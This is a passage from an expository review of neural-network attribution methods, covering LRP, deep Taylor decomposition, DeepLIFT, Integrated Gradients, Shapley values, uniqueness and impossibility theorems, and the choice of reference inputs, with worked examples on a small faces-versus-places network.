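The shares in each row add up to 1. The positive-weights rule keeps x₂ at 2 and lowers x₁ until the unit switches off, so x₁ gets all the credit. The rule for limited inputs lowers x₁ and raises x₂ together, towards the values that suppress the unit most, so both features get some credit. LRP users never have to specify a reference input, but according to this theory each rule contains one for every unit.

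Montavon and colleagues choose the root point according to the values that the inputs can take. They recommend the nearest root point for unrestricted inputs, the positive-weights rule for layers that follow a ReLU, and the limited-range rule for pixels. They tested the method on pairs of handwritten digits, using a network with 400 hidden units that had to output 100 if one of the two digits was between 0 and 3, and 0 otherwise. Sensitivity analysis assigned considerable relevance to the empty border of the image. A Taylor expansion of the whole network failed to account for a large part of the output. Deep Taylor decomposition gave only positive scores, and they added up to the output. The theory guarantees both properties for this kind of network, so the experiment confirms the calculation but is weak evidence that the network relied on the highlighted pixels.

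To apply the rules layer by layer in deeper networks, Montavon and colleagues also assume that a unit's relevance is its activation multiplied by a positive constant. Sixt and Landgraf object that this factor can be constant only near the input, because a unit's relevance also depends on the layers above it.

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its slope at a root point describes the actual input only if both lie in the same linear piece. Sixt and Landgraf prove that working layer by layer does not relax this requirement. They computed root points for 1,000 random inputs to a small three-layer network with random weights, and every rule they tested placed some root points in a different piece from the input. At some root points, the network's output was the same as at the input, so comparing the two points could not explain the output.

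Their other argument concerns how the root points move when the input changes slightly. If they stay fixed, the decomposition reduces to the gradient multiplied by the difference between the input and the root point. LRP-0, for example, fixes its root point at zero and equals gradient × input in a ReLU network without biases. If the root points move with the input, as they do for the positive-weights rule, their movement also affects the scores of the layers below. The theory sets no limit on this movement, so one could justify any heatmap by choosing the movement suitably.

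This is a strong objection to citing deep Taylor decomposition as a reason to trust LRP. A rule with no sound derivation may still identify the features that a network used, so the objection does not show that the heatmaps are wrong. But without the derivation, only tests can justify each rule.

### Biases and equivalent networks

LRP-0 conserves relevance exactly only if the network has no biases. In the faces-and-places network, the second scan (x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3) has a faces logit of 10. LRP-0 gives 3 to x₁, 9 to x₂ and −2 to the bias of h₁, so the features alone add up to 12. In a deep network, biases in every layer can absorb or add relevance.

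Bach and colleagues allow the bias's relevance to be divided among the inputs. Dividing the −2 equally gives scores of 2 and 8, while dividing it in proportion to what each feature supplied to h₁ gives 2.71 and 7.29. Both methods restore the total, but neither is better justified, because the bias is the same for every scan. Reporting the bias's relevance separately avoids this arbitrary choice and still accounts for the whole logit.

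LRP can also give different explanations for two networks that compute the same function. Suppose that the features in the worked network are never negative. Three units can then replace h₁ without changing the output for any input:

x₁ + x₂ = ReLU(2x₁) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

For the input (1, 2), the new units have the values 2, 1 and 0. The positive-weights rule in the first layer now gives 2 to x₁ and 1 to x₂, and h₂ still subtracts 1 from x₁. The scores are (1, 1), compared with (0, 2) for the original network. LRP-0 gives (−1, 3) for both networks.

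A defender of LRP can reply that it is meant to depend on the network's structure. Montavon and colleagues distinguish methods that treat a network as a function from those that pass messages through its units, and they present the structure as something to exploit. Two networks with different hidden units reach their answers differently, which may interest an engineer auditing one of them. The reply is less convincing in brain decoding, because a neuroscientist has no reason to draw different conclusions about the brain from two networks that agree on every possible scan.

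### When the later layers stop mattering

A heatmap that explains a network's logit for "cat" should differ from one that explains its logit for "dog". Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found that the positive-weights rule often produces nearly the same map for different classes. In the image network VGG-16, for example, its maps of one photograph for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical. They also compared maps for the correct class with maps for a random class on 200 images, using a similarity measure on which identical maps score 1. Rules with this fault scored very close to 1, and the other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8.

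The cause is repeated averaging. Suppose that each layer has a left and a right unit, and that the rule passes 70 per cent of the left unit's relevance to the left unit of the layer below and 30 per cent to the right, while the right unit's relevance splits 40 to 60. After one layer, the left unit holds 70 per cent of the relevance if it all started on the left, and 40 per cent if it all started on the right. After a second layer with the same shares, the figures are 61 and 52 per cent, a difference of 9 points. After five layers the difference is about a quarter of a point, so the result hardly depends on where the relevance started, even though the starting point is what distinguishes one class from another.

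Sixt and colleagues prove that long chains of non-negative shares converge in this way under fairly general conditions. Shares in LRP-0 can be negative or greater than 1, so the same averaging does not occur. In the worked network, LRP-0 splits the relevance of h₁ into shares of 1/3 and 2/3 and the relevance of h₂ into shares of 2 and −1, so the shares for the two units remain very different.

To measure the effect, they started the backward pass from pairs of random relevance values and checked whether the results pointed in the same direction. All the rules except LRP-0 and DeepLIFT gave a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. The alpha-beta rule still converged with α = 2 and β = 1. Larger values, α = 5 and β = 4, weakened the effect in VGG-16 but produced noisy maps. With the positive-weights rule, the median similarity exceeded 0.999999 even in a six-layer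 network.

Guided Backpropagation also failed their tests, though for a somewhat different reason: it removes negative signals in the backward pass. Sarpong and Commey list this kind of failure as typical of methods that modify the backward pass.

Mixing rules helps only partly. Sixt and colleagues tested VGG-16 with LRP-0 in the last layers and an alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers. The maps responded to changes in the last layers, but mainly whole regions became stronger or weaker while the fine detail stayed the same. Sixt and Landgraf explain that if the last convolutional layer has 8 × 8 positions, the layers above it can only rescale the map on an 8 × 8 grid. In ResNet-50, another image network, the mixture did not solve the problem even at this coarse level.

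One result seemed to contradict these findings. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) tested explanations on a network that answers questions about pictures of simple objects. The researchers knew which objects each question concerned, so they could check whether a heatmap highlighted them. The positive-weights rule did well. Sixt and Landgraf trained a similar network and compared 1,000 heatmaps. The map changed noticeably when they asked a different question, but not when they explained a wrong answer to the same question. They traced this to the network's design, which combines the question with the image features before the final layers. The question can therefore influence the map through the activations, even if the layers that choose the answer have no effect on it. So a map can mark the right object without explaining why the network answered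 "cube" rather than "sphere".

Sixt and colleagues also replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting at the last layer, and found that many maps barely changed. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) disputes this kind of test. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) summarise the argument in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*. Randomising from the top tends to preserve the scale of the activations, so units with large activations still contribute strongly, and some similarity between the maps is to be expected. The 2022 paper also points out that these tests rank methods differently from tests that remove relevant pixels. These are good reasons not to rely on randomisation alone, but they don't explain why the cat and spaniel maps match, because that network still had its trained weights.

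Zheng and colleagues argue that maps of this type show which input information reaches the decision and do not score the parts of the input. Discarding negative terms makes the backward signal resemble the input. They prove that, for a network with one hidden layer, random weights and very many units, the resulting map is approximately the image itself. This would explain why such maps can look convincing even in untrained networks. It also means such a map cannot serve as an attribution in the usual sense.

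The fault may do little harm in some uses. Sixt and colleagues mention the diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease from brain scans, where local signs of the disease may be enough for a prediction and the scan contains little evidence against it. The fault is more of a problem in decoding a mental state, because a scan can contain evidence for both faces and places, and a map that is the same for both cannot show which evidence determined the prediction.

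### Applying LRP to arbitrary architectures

Standard software computes gradients automatically for almost any network, but LRP has usually required a separate implementation for each architecture, with rules for its particular modules. A module combines several elementary calculations, so a new type of module needs a new rule even if the calculations inside it are familiar. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) avoids this with DynamicLRP, which assigns rules to elementary calculations such as additions and matrix multiplications.

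DynamicLRP works on the computation graph, the record of calculations that software keeps to compute gradients, which lacks some values that LRP needs. For c = a + b, the derivative with respect to each term is 1 whatever the terms are, so the software does not store a and b, but LRP needs both values to divide the relevance of c. When DynamicLRP reaches a missing value, it sets up a placeholder, which Lee and Millan Arias call a promise, and follows the graph further back until it finds a stored value. From there it recalculates a and b, divides the relevance, and carries the result down the path it has already followed. The running time grows with the size of the graph at the same rate as an ordinary backward pass, but the placeholders take up extra memory.

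DynamicLRP's rules for 47 operations covered 31,440 of the 31,465 calculations in 15 models for images, sound and text. One of these models was Mamba, which has a very different design from most current language models. The remaining 25 calculations involve two types of operation that existing rules could easily accommodate. Coverage means only that a rule exists for each calculation, not that the resulting explanation is faithful. Lee and Millan Arias tested faithfulness on four of the models.

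DynamicLRP was compared with other methods on two image models by blurring parts of each picture in order of relevance, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least, and measuring the area between the two output curves. A larger area is better. On VGG16, DynamicLRP scored 1.77, compared with 1.69 for an existing LRP library and 1.50 for SmoothGrad. On a vision transformer (an image model with an architecture common in language models), it scored 1.46, the same as a specialised version of LRP with its own rules for attention. DynamicLRP was faster than the specialised version, at 9.7 images per second against 6.0, but used 1.6 gigabytes of memory instead of 0.96.

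A method that works with elementary calculations still needs a rule for dividing relevance. For additions, Lee and Millan Arias propose dividing it in proportion to the absolute values of the terms. If a = 3, b = −1 and their sum has a relevance of 2, then a gets 1.5 and b gets 0.5, although b lowered the sum. Bach and colleagues used this kind of split as their example of an implausible decomposition. If the example network computed its output by adding h₁ and −h₂, applying this rule and then LRP-0 would give 1.5 to x₁ and 0.5 to x₂. LRP-0 alone ranks the two inputs in the opposite order, with scores of −1 and 3.

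The settings also still need tuning by hand. For the vision transformer, Lee and Millan Arias set γ to 130 in the convolutional layer and 0.001 in the linear layers, and sent relevance through only one of the two matrix multiplications in each attention module.

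## Reference-based attribution: explaining a difference from a neutral input

Reference-based attribution compares the input with a neutral reference, such as a black photograph or a brain map of zeros. The difference between the two outputs can be large even where the gradient is zero. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, illustrate this with a small network that computes

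y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)

The output is 0 when both features are 0. It rises with their sum until the sum reaches 1, then stays at 1. At x₁ = x₂ = 1 the output is saturated, so both derivatives are zero. Both occlusion scores are zero too, because either feature alone keeps the output at 1. Yet the output is 1 higher than at the reference, and only the two features can account for the rise.

### Integrated Gradients

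Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, deal with saturation by collecting the gradient on the way from the reference to the input. Their method, Integrated Gradients, averages each partial derivative along the straight line between the two and multiplies the average by the change in the feature:

rᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the input. In the saturated example, both derivatives are 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so each feature scores 0.5.

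Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let g(α) be the output at position α on the line, so that g(0) = f(x′) and g(1) = f(x). By the chain rule, the slope of g is

g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′))

Integrating the left-hand side from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0), which is f(x) − f(x′). Integrating the right-hand side over the same range gives the sum of all the scores, so the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′).

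Integrated gradients still gives scores if the line from the reference to the input only crosses the kinks of the ReLUs. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, mention a case where the line runs along a kink instead. If a model returns the larger of two features, the reference is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 1), the partial derivatives don't exist anywhere on the line, so the method gives no scores.

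In practice, software replaces the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced points:

rᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · (1/m) · Σₖ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k = 1, …, m

The network that tells faces from places shows how this works. Its faces logit is 2h₁ − h₂, with h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁). On the line from (0, 0) to the first scan, (2, 1), h₁ switches on after a quarter of the distance and h₂ stays off. The derivatives are therefore 0 for the first quarter and then 2 for x₁ and 4 for x₂. The scores are

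x₁: 2 × 0.75 × 2 = 3

x₂: 1 × 0.75 × 4 = 3

They add up to the logit of 6, whereas gradient × input gave a total of 8. The numerical sum comes to 6.4 with 10 points and 6.08 with 50. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5 per cent of the correct value, though they needed 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation network. They advise users to check the total and add points if it is not close enough.

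### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, needs only one backward pass. It runs the network on the reference input and records each unit's activation, called its reference activation. It then works with the difference (Δ) between each unit's actual activation and its reference activation. The contributions of a unit's inputs must add up to that unit's difference.

To carry contributions from layer to layer, DeepLIFT uses multipliers. If C is the contribution of a unit x to the difference in a later unit t, the multiplier is

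m(x, t) = C / Δx

This is like a derivative, except that the changes are finite. Multipliers also have a chain rule. If the units y lie between x and z, then

m(x, z) = Σ m(x, y) · m(y, z), summed over all y

A feature's score is its multiplier to the output times its own difference from the reference.

The Linear rule covers weighted sums, where the multiplier is the weight. The bias cancels because it is the same for the reference and the input. The Rescale rule covers ReLUs and other functions of a single number, where the multiplier is the change in the function's output divided by the change in its input.

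For the first scan and a reference of zeros, the sum in h₁ rises from −1 to 3 and the activation from 0 to 3, so the multiplier is 3/4. The sum in h₂ falls from 0 to −1 and the activation stays at 0, so the multiplier is 0. The scores are

x₁: 2 × (3/4) × 1 × 2 = 3

x₂: 2 × (3/4) × 2 × 1 = 3

Integrated Gradients gave the same scores as the Rescale rule. The two methods always agree in a network with one hidden layer, because the Rescale multiplier equals the average slope of the ReLU along the straight line from the reference to the input. In deeper networks, their scores can differ.

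DeepLIFT also avoids the sudden jumps of gradient × input. For a unit that computes ReLU(x − 10), gradient × input jumps from 0 to 10.1 as x rises from just below 10 to 10.1, although the unit's output is then only 0.1. With a reference of 0, DeepLIFT assigns x a score of 0.1.

The Rescale rule can go wrong when positive and negative inputs cancel inside a unit. A network can compute the smaller of two features as

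min(x₁, x₂) = x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

For the input (3, 1), the output is 1. The ReLU receives 3 from x₁ and −1 from x₂, and its multiplier is 1. So x₁ contributes 3 directly and −3 through the ReLU, for a score of 0, and x₂ gets a score of 1. But removing either input alone would reduce the output to 0.

Shrikumar and colleagues designed the RevealCancel rule for such cases. It treats the positive and negative inputs to a unit as two groups. Each group's effect is the average of what it does before and after the other group joins in:

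positive group: ½ · [(3 − 0) + (2 − 0)] = 2.5

negative group: ½ · [(0 − 0) + (2 − 3)] = −0.5

The score of x₁ is now 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, and that of x₂ is also 0.5.

The difference appeared in an experiment with artificial DNA. Shrikumar and colleagues generated random sequences of 200 letters, inserted binding patterns for two proteins, GATA1 and TAL1, and trained a network to detect, among other things, whether a sequence contained both. Like the minimum, this task requires two things at once. Gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and the Rescale rule sometimes missed the TAL1 pattern. Using RevealCancel in the fully connected layer corrected this, but using it in the convolutional layers as well made the scores noisier, probably because RevealCancel can assign credit to weak signals that never switch a unit on. The Rescale rule ignores these signals.

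The handwritten-digit test was to choose which pixels to erase to turn one digit into another, such as an 8 into a 3. RevealCancel worked best in every layer. Integrated Gradients did about as well as gradient × input, so saturation was probably rare in that network.

### Shapley values

RevealCancel borrows its averaging from the Shapley value, a concept in game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. In attribution, the members are the features. Starting from the reference, one switches the features to their actual values one at a time and records how much the output changes at each step. A feature's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders:

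rᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of features that does not contain i. Here v(S) is the output when the features in S have their actual values and the rest have their reference values.

In the faces-and-places example, the logit is 2 with only x₁ switched on, 1 with only x₂, and 6 with both. So x₁ adds 2 if it is switched on first and 5 if it is switched on second, an average of 3.5. In the same way, x₂ adds 1 or 4, an average of 2.5.

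In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) recommend Shapley values because they are the only additive scores with three properties. The scores add up to the output, an absent feature scores zero, and a feature's score does not fall if the model changes in a way that never reduces the feature's effect. Their version, SHAP, defines v(S) as the model's expected output when only the features in S are known.

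Computing Shapley values exactly is infeasible for an image or a brain scan because the number of feature sets doubles with every added feature. Lundberg and Lee therefore proposed Deep SHAP, which uses DeepLIFT as a fast approximation. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) classifies DeepLIFT's estimates as biased. Even with two features, the Rescale rule gives 3 and 3 where the Shapley values are 3.5 and 2.5.

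### Averaging over many references

The original Deep SHAP used one reference, the average of the data. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2019) proved that one should instead compute the scores for each reference separately and then average them. The resulting method is DeepLIFT SHAP, which many papers also call DeepSHAP.

The order of the steps matters because a network's output for an average input is generally not the average of its outputs. Suppose there are two references for the first scan, (0, 0) and (2, 0), with faces logits of 0 and 2:

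| Reference | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Average of the two explanations | 1.5 | 3.5 | 5 |
| Single reference at the average, (1, 0) | 2 | 4 | 6 |

The scores in the averaged explanation sum to 5, the difference between the scan's logit of 6 and the references' mean logit of 1. The single average reference has a logit of 0, so using it gives different scores, which sum to 6.

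Chen and colleagues' proof assumes that the values filled in from a reference need not be consistent with the values kept from the input. This departs from the conditional expectation in Lundberg and Lee's definition, so the Shapley values being approximated can depend on unrealistic combinations of the two. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) extends the averaging procedure to chains of models, such as a neural network whose output feeds a decision tree.

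Expected Gradients applies the same idea to Integrated Gradients. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, define its scores as

rᵢ = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′))]

The expectation E is an average over references x′ drawn from the data and positions α drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The software can estimate it by repeatedly drawing one reference and one point on the line and computing the gradient there, which avoids calculating a full integral for every reference. With more draws, the total approaches f(x) minus the average output over the references, and it matches exactly only in the limit.

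Erion and colleagues wanted a method fast enough to use during training, where they penalised networks for undesirable explanations. On synthetic data, their method, Expected Gradients, did better than Integrated Gradients on 17 of 18 metrics, often by a small margin, such as 3.73 against 3.67. The metrics are close variants of one another, so this is weaker evidence than 17 independent successes would be.

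*Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) calls the method Gradient SHAP and notes that it reduces to a random estimate of Integrated Gradients if all the draws use the same reference. If the draws use different references, the method no longer explains the difference between two particular inputs, which is what a bank needs when it wants to know why this quarter's forecast differs from the last one.

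### The axioms

Since experiments can confuse the faults of a method with those of the model or the test, Sundararajan and colleagues proposed to judge methods by axioms instead:

- Sensitivity: if the input and the reference differ in only one feature and have different outputs, that feature gets a non-zero score. A companion axiom, which later papers call dummy, requires a score of zero for any feature that the function does not depend on.
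- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function get the same scores.
- Completeness: the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′).
- Linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores.
- Symmetry: if swapping two features never changes the output, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the reference, they get equal scores.

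Integrated Gradients satisfies all of these properties. The plain gradient violates sensitivity because it is zero where the output is saturated. LRP and DeepLIFT violate implementation invariance. For one pair of equivalent networks, DeepLIFT scores the same feature 1.5 in one and 2 in the other. Whether this is a fault depends on whether the user is studying the network itself or using it to study something else.

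### What the uniqueness theorems assume

Many other methods satisfy most of these axioms. Integrated Gradients follows the straight line from the reference to the input, but one can collect the gradient along any other path, and the proof of completeness still works. For the first scan, three routes from (0, 0) to (2, 1) give

| Route | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ changes first, then x₂ | 2 | 4 |
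| x₂ changes first, then x₁ | 5 | 1 |
| Straight line | 3 | 3 |

The Shapley values, 3.5 and 2.5, are the average of the two routes that change one feature at a time.

Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that path methods are the only ones to satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness, and that Integrated Gradients is the only symmetric one among them. They conceded that averages over several paths, such as the Shapley value, can satisfy the axioms too. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) showed that the first claim is false as stated. The claim relies on a cost-sharing theorem that assumes more demand never lowers a project's cost and nobody pays a negative share. These assumptions need not hold for a neural network, because its output can fall as a feature rises and attribution scores can be negative.

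Their counterexample, a path that overshoots and turns back, satisfies the four axioms but can give a feature a negative score even in a model whose output never falls as the features increase. To exclude such paths, they add an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, under which no score may be negative if moving any feature from its reference value towards its actual value never lowers the output. The methods that satisfy this axiom together with completeness, linearity and dummy are exactly the monotone path methods, whose paths never turn back, and averages of them.

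The symmetry claim also has a gap, which Lerma and Lucas pointed out in 2021. The axiom applies only when two features have equal values, so a method can follow the straight line in those cases and a curve in all others and still satisfy it.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn repaired the argument in several ways. Each row of the table gives a set of conditions that only Integrated Gradients satisfies.

| Methods considered | Axioms |
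|---|---|
| Methods that follow one monotone path | Symmetry, affine scale invariance |
| All methods with a reference input | Completeness, linearity, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance, proportionality |
| All methods with a reference input | Completeness, linearity, dummy, non-decreasing positivity, symmetric monotonicity |
| All methods with a reference input, for smooth (analytic) models | A fixed division for products of powers, continuity |

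Affine scale invariance means that changing a feature's units, for example from Fahrenheit to Celsius, does not change the scores. Proportionality requires each feature's score to be proportional to its value when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the reference is zero. Symmetric monotonicity requires that if one feature has a steeper effect than another everywhere, its score per unit of change be at least as high.

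The last row shows how much such a condition can determine the result in advance. For the product x₁²·x₂ with a reference of zero, Integrated Gradients gives two thirds of the output to x₁ and one third to x₂, in proportion to their exponents. The Shapley value gives each feature half. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn find the division by exponents fairer. But setting either feature to zero makes the output zero, which is a good reason for equal shares. Sundararajan and colleagues similarly call the choice between Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value for min(x₁, x₂) somewhat subjective.

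None of the theorems determines which reference input to use. Chen and colleagues use a model that predicts mortality to show how much this choice can matter. A 67-year-old man's high predicted risk was due mainly to his age and sex when the reference was the general population, but neither was important when the reference was other men over 60. The theorems also cover only some methods. The one in the first row of the table considers only single-path methods, which excludes Shapley values. All of them exclude DeepLIFT and LRP, because they define a method's scores as depending only on the function, the input and the reference. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn themselves doubt that there is a single best method.

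In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) think the axioms are too restrictive. They prove that for a smooth model, completeness, linearity and dummy force the scores to equal the gradient times the difference from the reference, plus a remainder. If slight changes to the model also change the scores only slightly, the remainder is small for a nearly linear model. They extend the argument to ReLU networks by smoothing the kinks, but the upper bound on the remainder grows indefinitely as the smoothing becomes finer, so we can conclude little from it about a real ReLU network. In the faces-and-places network, the scores of 3 and 3 are well below the 4 and 4 from gradient × input.

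### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that scores from any complete and linear method, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP, may not help a user at all in inferring how the model behaves near the input. For example, a feature's score may not help the user tell whether the output would rise or stay the same if that feature increased a little.

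They treat the question as a statistical test between two possible behaviours, such as "rising" and "falling". The test may use only the scores, and it has to work for every model in the class under consideration. Its quality depends on two rates: how often it recognises a rising model as rising, and how often it recognises a falling model as falling. The theorem states that, in the worst case,

rate for rising models + rate for falling models ≤ 1

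A coin toss achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no such test can guarantee better results than guessing.

The theorem has two main conditions. First, the reference, or at least some of the references if there are several, must lie outside the neighbourhood that the question concerns. Second, the class of models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with a simple piecewise linear function elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this second condition, but linear models do not.

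A single feature is enough to see why the theorem holds. Let the reference be 0 and the input 1. Completeness then fixes the score at f(1) − f(0), whatever the function does in between:

| Model | Slope at the input | Score |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 |
| 2x − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) | 0 | 1 |
| 3x − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5) | −1 | 1 |
| 2 − x | −1 | −1 |

In the top three models, a small increase in the feature raises the output, leaves it unchanged or lowers it, but all three have a score of 1. The bottom two models are identical for every x above 0.5 but have opposite scores. Linearity extends the problem to models with many features. Bilodeau and colleagues use a weak version of this axiom, under which a feature that acts independently of the others gets the score it would have on its own. Any of these functions can therefore be part of a larger model without a change in the feature's score.

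The plain gradient distinguishes between these cases. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it always identifies whether the output reacts to small enough changes in a feature. The scores of 1 in the table are still correct as contributions, because the output is 1 higher at the input than at the reference, but it is a mistake to read them as sensitivities.

A worst-case theorem does not show how often the mistake happens in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate the frequency for the simple models a·xⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a normal distribution and the input is 1. For a certain range of reference distributions, the score and the slope have opposite signs in 25 to 50 per cent of the models.

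They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They used the scores to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output reacted strongly to the feature. Integrated Gradients and SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. On the tabular data, gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a simple model around the input, sometimes did much better. On the images, no method did much better than guessing, so completeness and linearity cannot fully explain the poor results.

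These results concern particular tasks, and Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first and then querying the model directly. To test whether the output reacts to a feature, a user can change the feature at random within a chosen range and rerun the model. Suppose the output never changes faster than the feature, and the user wants to detect a change of at least 1 per cent in the output when the feature changes by up to 5 per cent. By their formula, five runs have a 92 per cent probability of detecting it. For ten features that can change together, the number of runs needed rises to about 20,000, because it grows exponentially with the number of features.

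No one could search all combinations of voxels in a brain scan this way. But a neuroscientist can test whether more activity in one region would strengthen the decision for "faces" by raising the activity there by a few amounts and checking the network's output each time. A positive score from Integrated Gradients does not show whether it would, even if the score is exact.

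## What makes a reference input neutral

Reference-based attribution requires a neutral input, but researchers use "neutral" in four senses. A neutral input may contain no signal, like a black photograph. It may instead be the average of the data, leave the model undecided, or be typical of the training data.

A neutral reference input would contain no signal, resemble the training data and give every class the same probability, but inputs rarely have all three properties. A black photograph contains no signal, but few photographs in a training set look like it. The average of many photographs is a uniform grey, which is no more typical. In the network that tells faces from places, setting both features to zero gives logits of 0 for faces and 1 for places, so the network assigns places a probability of 73 per cent even though the input is empty.

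What counts as a neutral output depends on the task. *WOMBAT* (2026), a benchmark of networks that detect patterns in molecules, defines a neutral input as one with a neutral prediction. It uses zeros as the reference because all its networks predict "no pattern" for them. A network that must choose between faces and places has no equivalent output, so only a tie between the two would be neutral. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference with a near-zero score for the class in question, which is a different condition because the network may still give another class a high score.

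### One product, two references

Sarpong and Commey use a two-feature model to show how much the reference matters. The model multiplies its features:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁·x₂

At (1, 1) the output is 1. The derivative with respect to each feature is the value of the other feature. On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) both values equal α, so Integrated Gradients gives

x₁: 1 × ∫₀¹ α dα = ½

x₂: 1 × ∫₀¹ α dα = ½

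On the line from (1, 0) to (1, 1), x₁ stays at 1 and only x₂ changes. The scores are

x₁: 0 × ∫₀¹ α dα = 0

x₂: 1 × ∫₀¹ 1 dα = 1

Two references can give different explanations of the same decision without either being wrong. For example, a lamp might light only if it is plugged in and switched on. If the reference is a lamp that is unplugged and switched off, the plug and the switch share the credit for the light. If the reference is a lamp that is plugged in but switched off, the switch gets all the credit. The output is 0 at both references and both sets of scores add up to 1, so we can't use completeness or a rule about the reference's output to choose between the references.

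There may still be a reason to avoid (1, 0). If the two features are always equal in the training data, the model's output at (1, 0) is an extrapolation. The line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) contains only inputs with equal features.

### The usual choices and their defects

Integrated Gradients multiplies by the difference from the reference, so a feature that equals its reference value scores zero, however much the model relies on it. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) used a black reference to explain a network's decision on a photograph of a killer whale, and the heatmap did not highlight the black parts of the whale. Any other single colour causes the same problem for pixels of that colour. In their more worrying medical example, a model has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, and a patient has a reading of 0, which would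 be fatal. With a reference of zero, blood sugar contributes nothing to the explanation of the patient's high risk.

The meaning of zero also depends on how the researchers prepared the data. If they subtracted the mean from every feature, a reference of zeros is the average input. If they rescaled every feature to run from 0 to 1, a reference of zeros is an input with every feature at its minimum.

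One can make the reference differ from the input at every pixel by setting each reference pixel to whichever end of its range is farther from the input pixel's value. But the resulting image contains a lot of information about the original, as Sturmfels and colleagues point out, so it can hardly represent missing information.

A blurred copy of the input looks more like a photograph with the information removed. Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, so a pixel that resembles its neighbours hardly changes and gets little credit. Edges and fine texture therefore get more credit than the inside of a large, even surface.

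Random noise is not biased toward any colour, but some of the photograph's pixels will match a single noise image by chance and score close to zero. Averaging over many noise images removes these artefacts. Sturmfels and colleagues also tried noise centred on the photograph itself, but in a linear model this gives every feature an average score of zero, because the noise raises each feature as often as it lowers it.

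The mean of the data is a common reference in weather and climate research. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), a tool for explaining Earth-system models, uses the long-term average of each field. A positive score then means that a feature raised the prediction relative to the model's prediction for average conditions. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) tested a mean reference on the Lorenz system, three equations whose solution circles irregularly around two centres, tracing a butterfly shape. All three variables scored low near the middle of that shape. A reference close to those states would be expected to give low scores there, whatever the model does. The study warns that the mean may be a state that never occurs, which is common in data with many variables. It suggests using the average for the time of year, a reference forecast or another run from the same ensemble, depending on the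 aim.

Samples from the training data are at least real inputs. Expected Gradients averages attributions over many of them, but according to *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023), it often overestimates the importance of irrelevant background. This is probably because the backgrounds of other photographs differ from the input's background almost everywhere, so the method multiplies the gradients there by large differences.

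A counterfactual reference is an input that the model assigns to another class. It suits the question of why the network chose faces rather than places, but only if the explanation covers both logits. For example, the small network classifies the scan (1, 3) as places, so this scan can serve as the reference for the faces scan (2, 1). The faces logit falls from 10 at the reference to 6 at the faces scan. Its scores are 2.67 for x₁ and −6.67 for x₂, which sum to −4 and so count against the faces decision. However, the faces logit minus the places logit rises from −3 to 2, and Integrated Gradients divides this rise of 5 into 3.67 for x₁ and 1.33 for x₂. Using a different places scan as the reference would give different scores.

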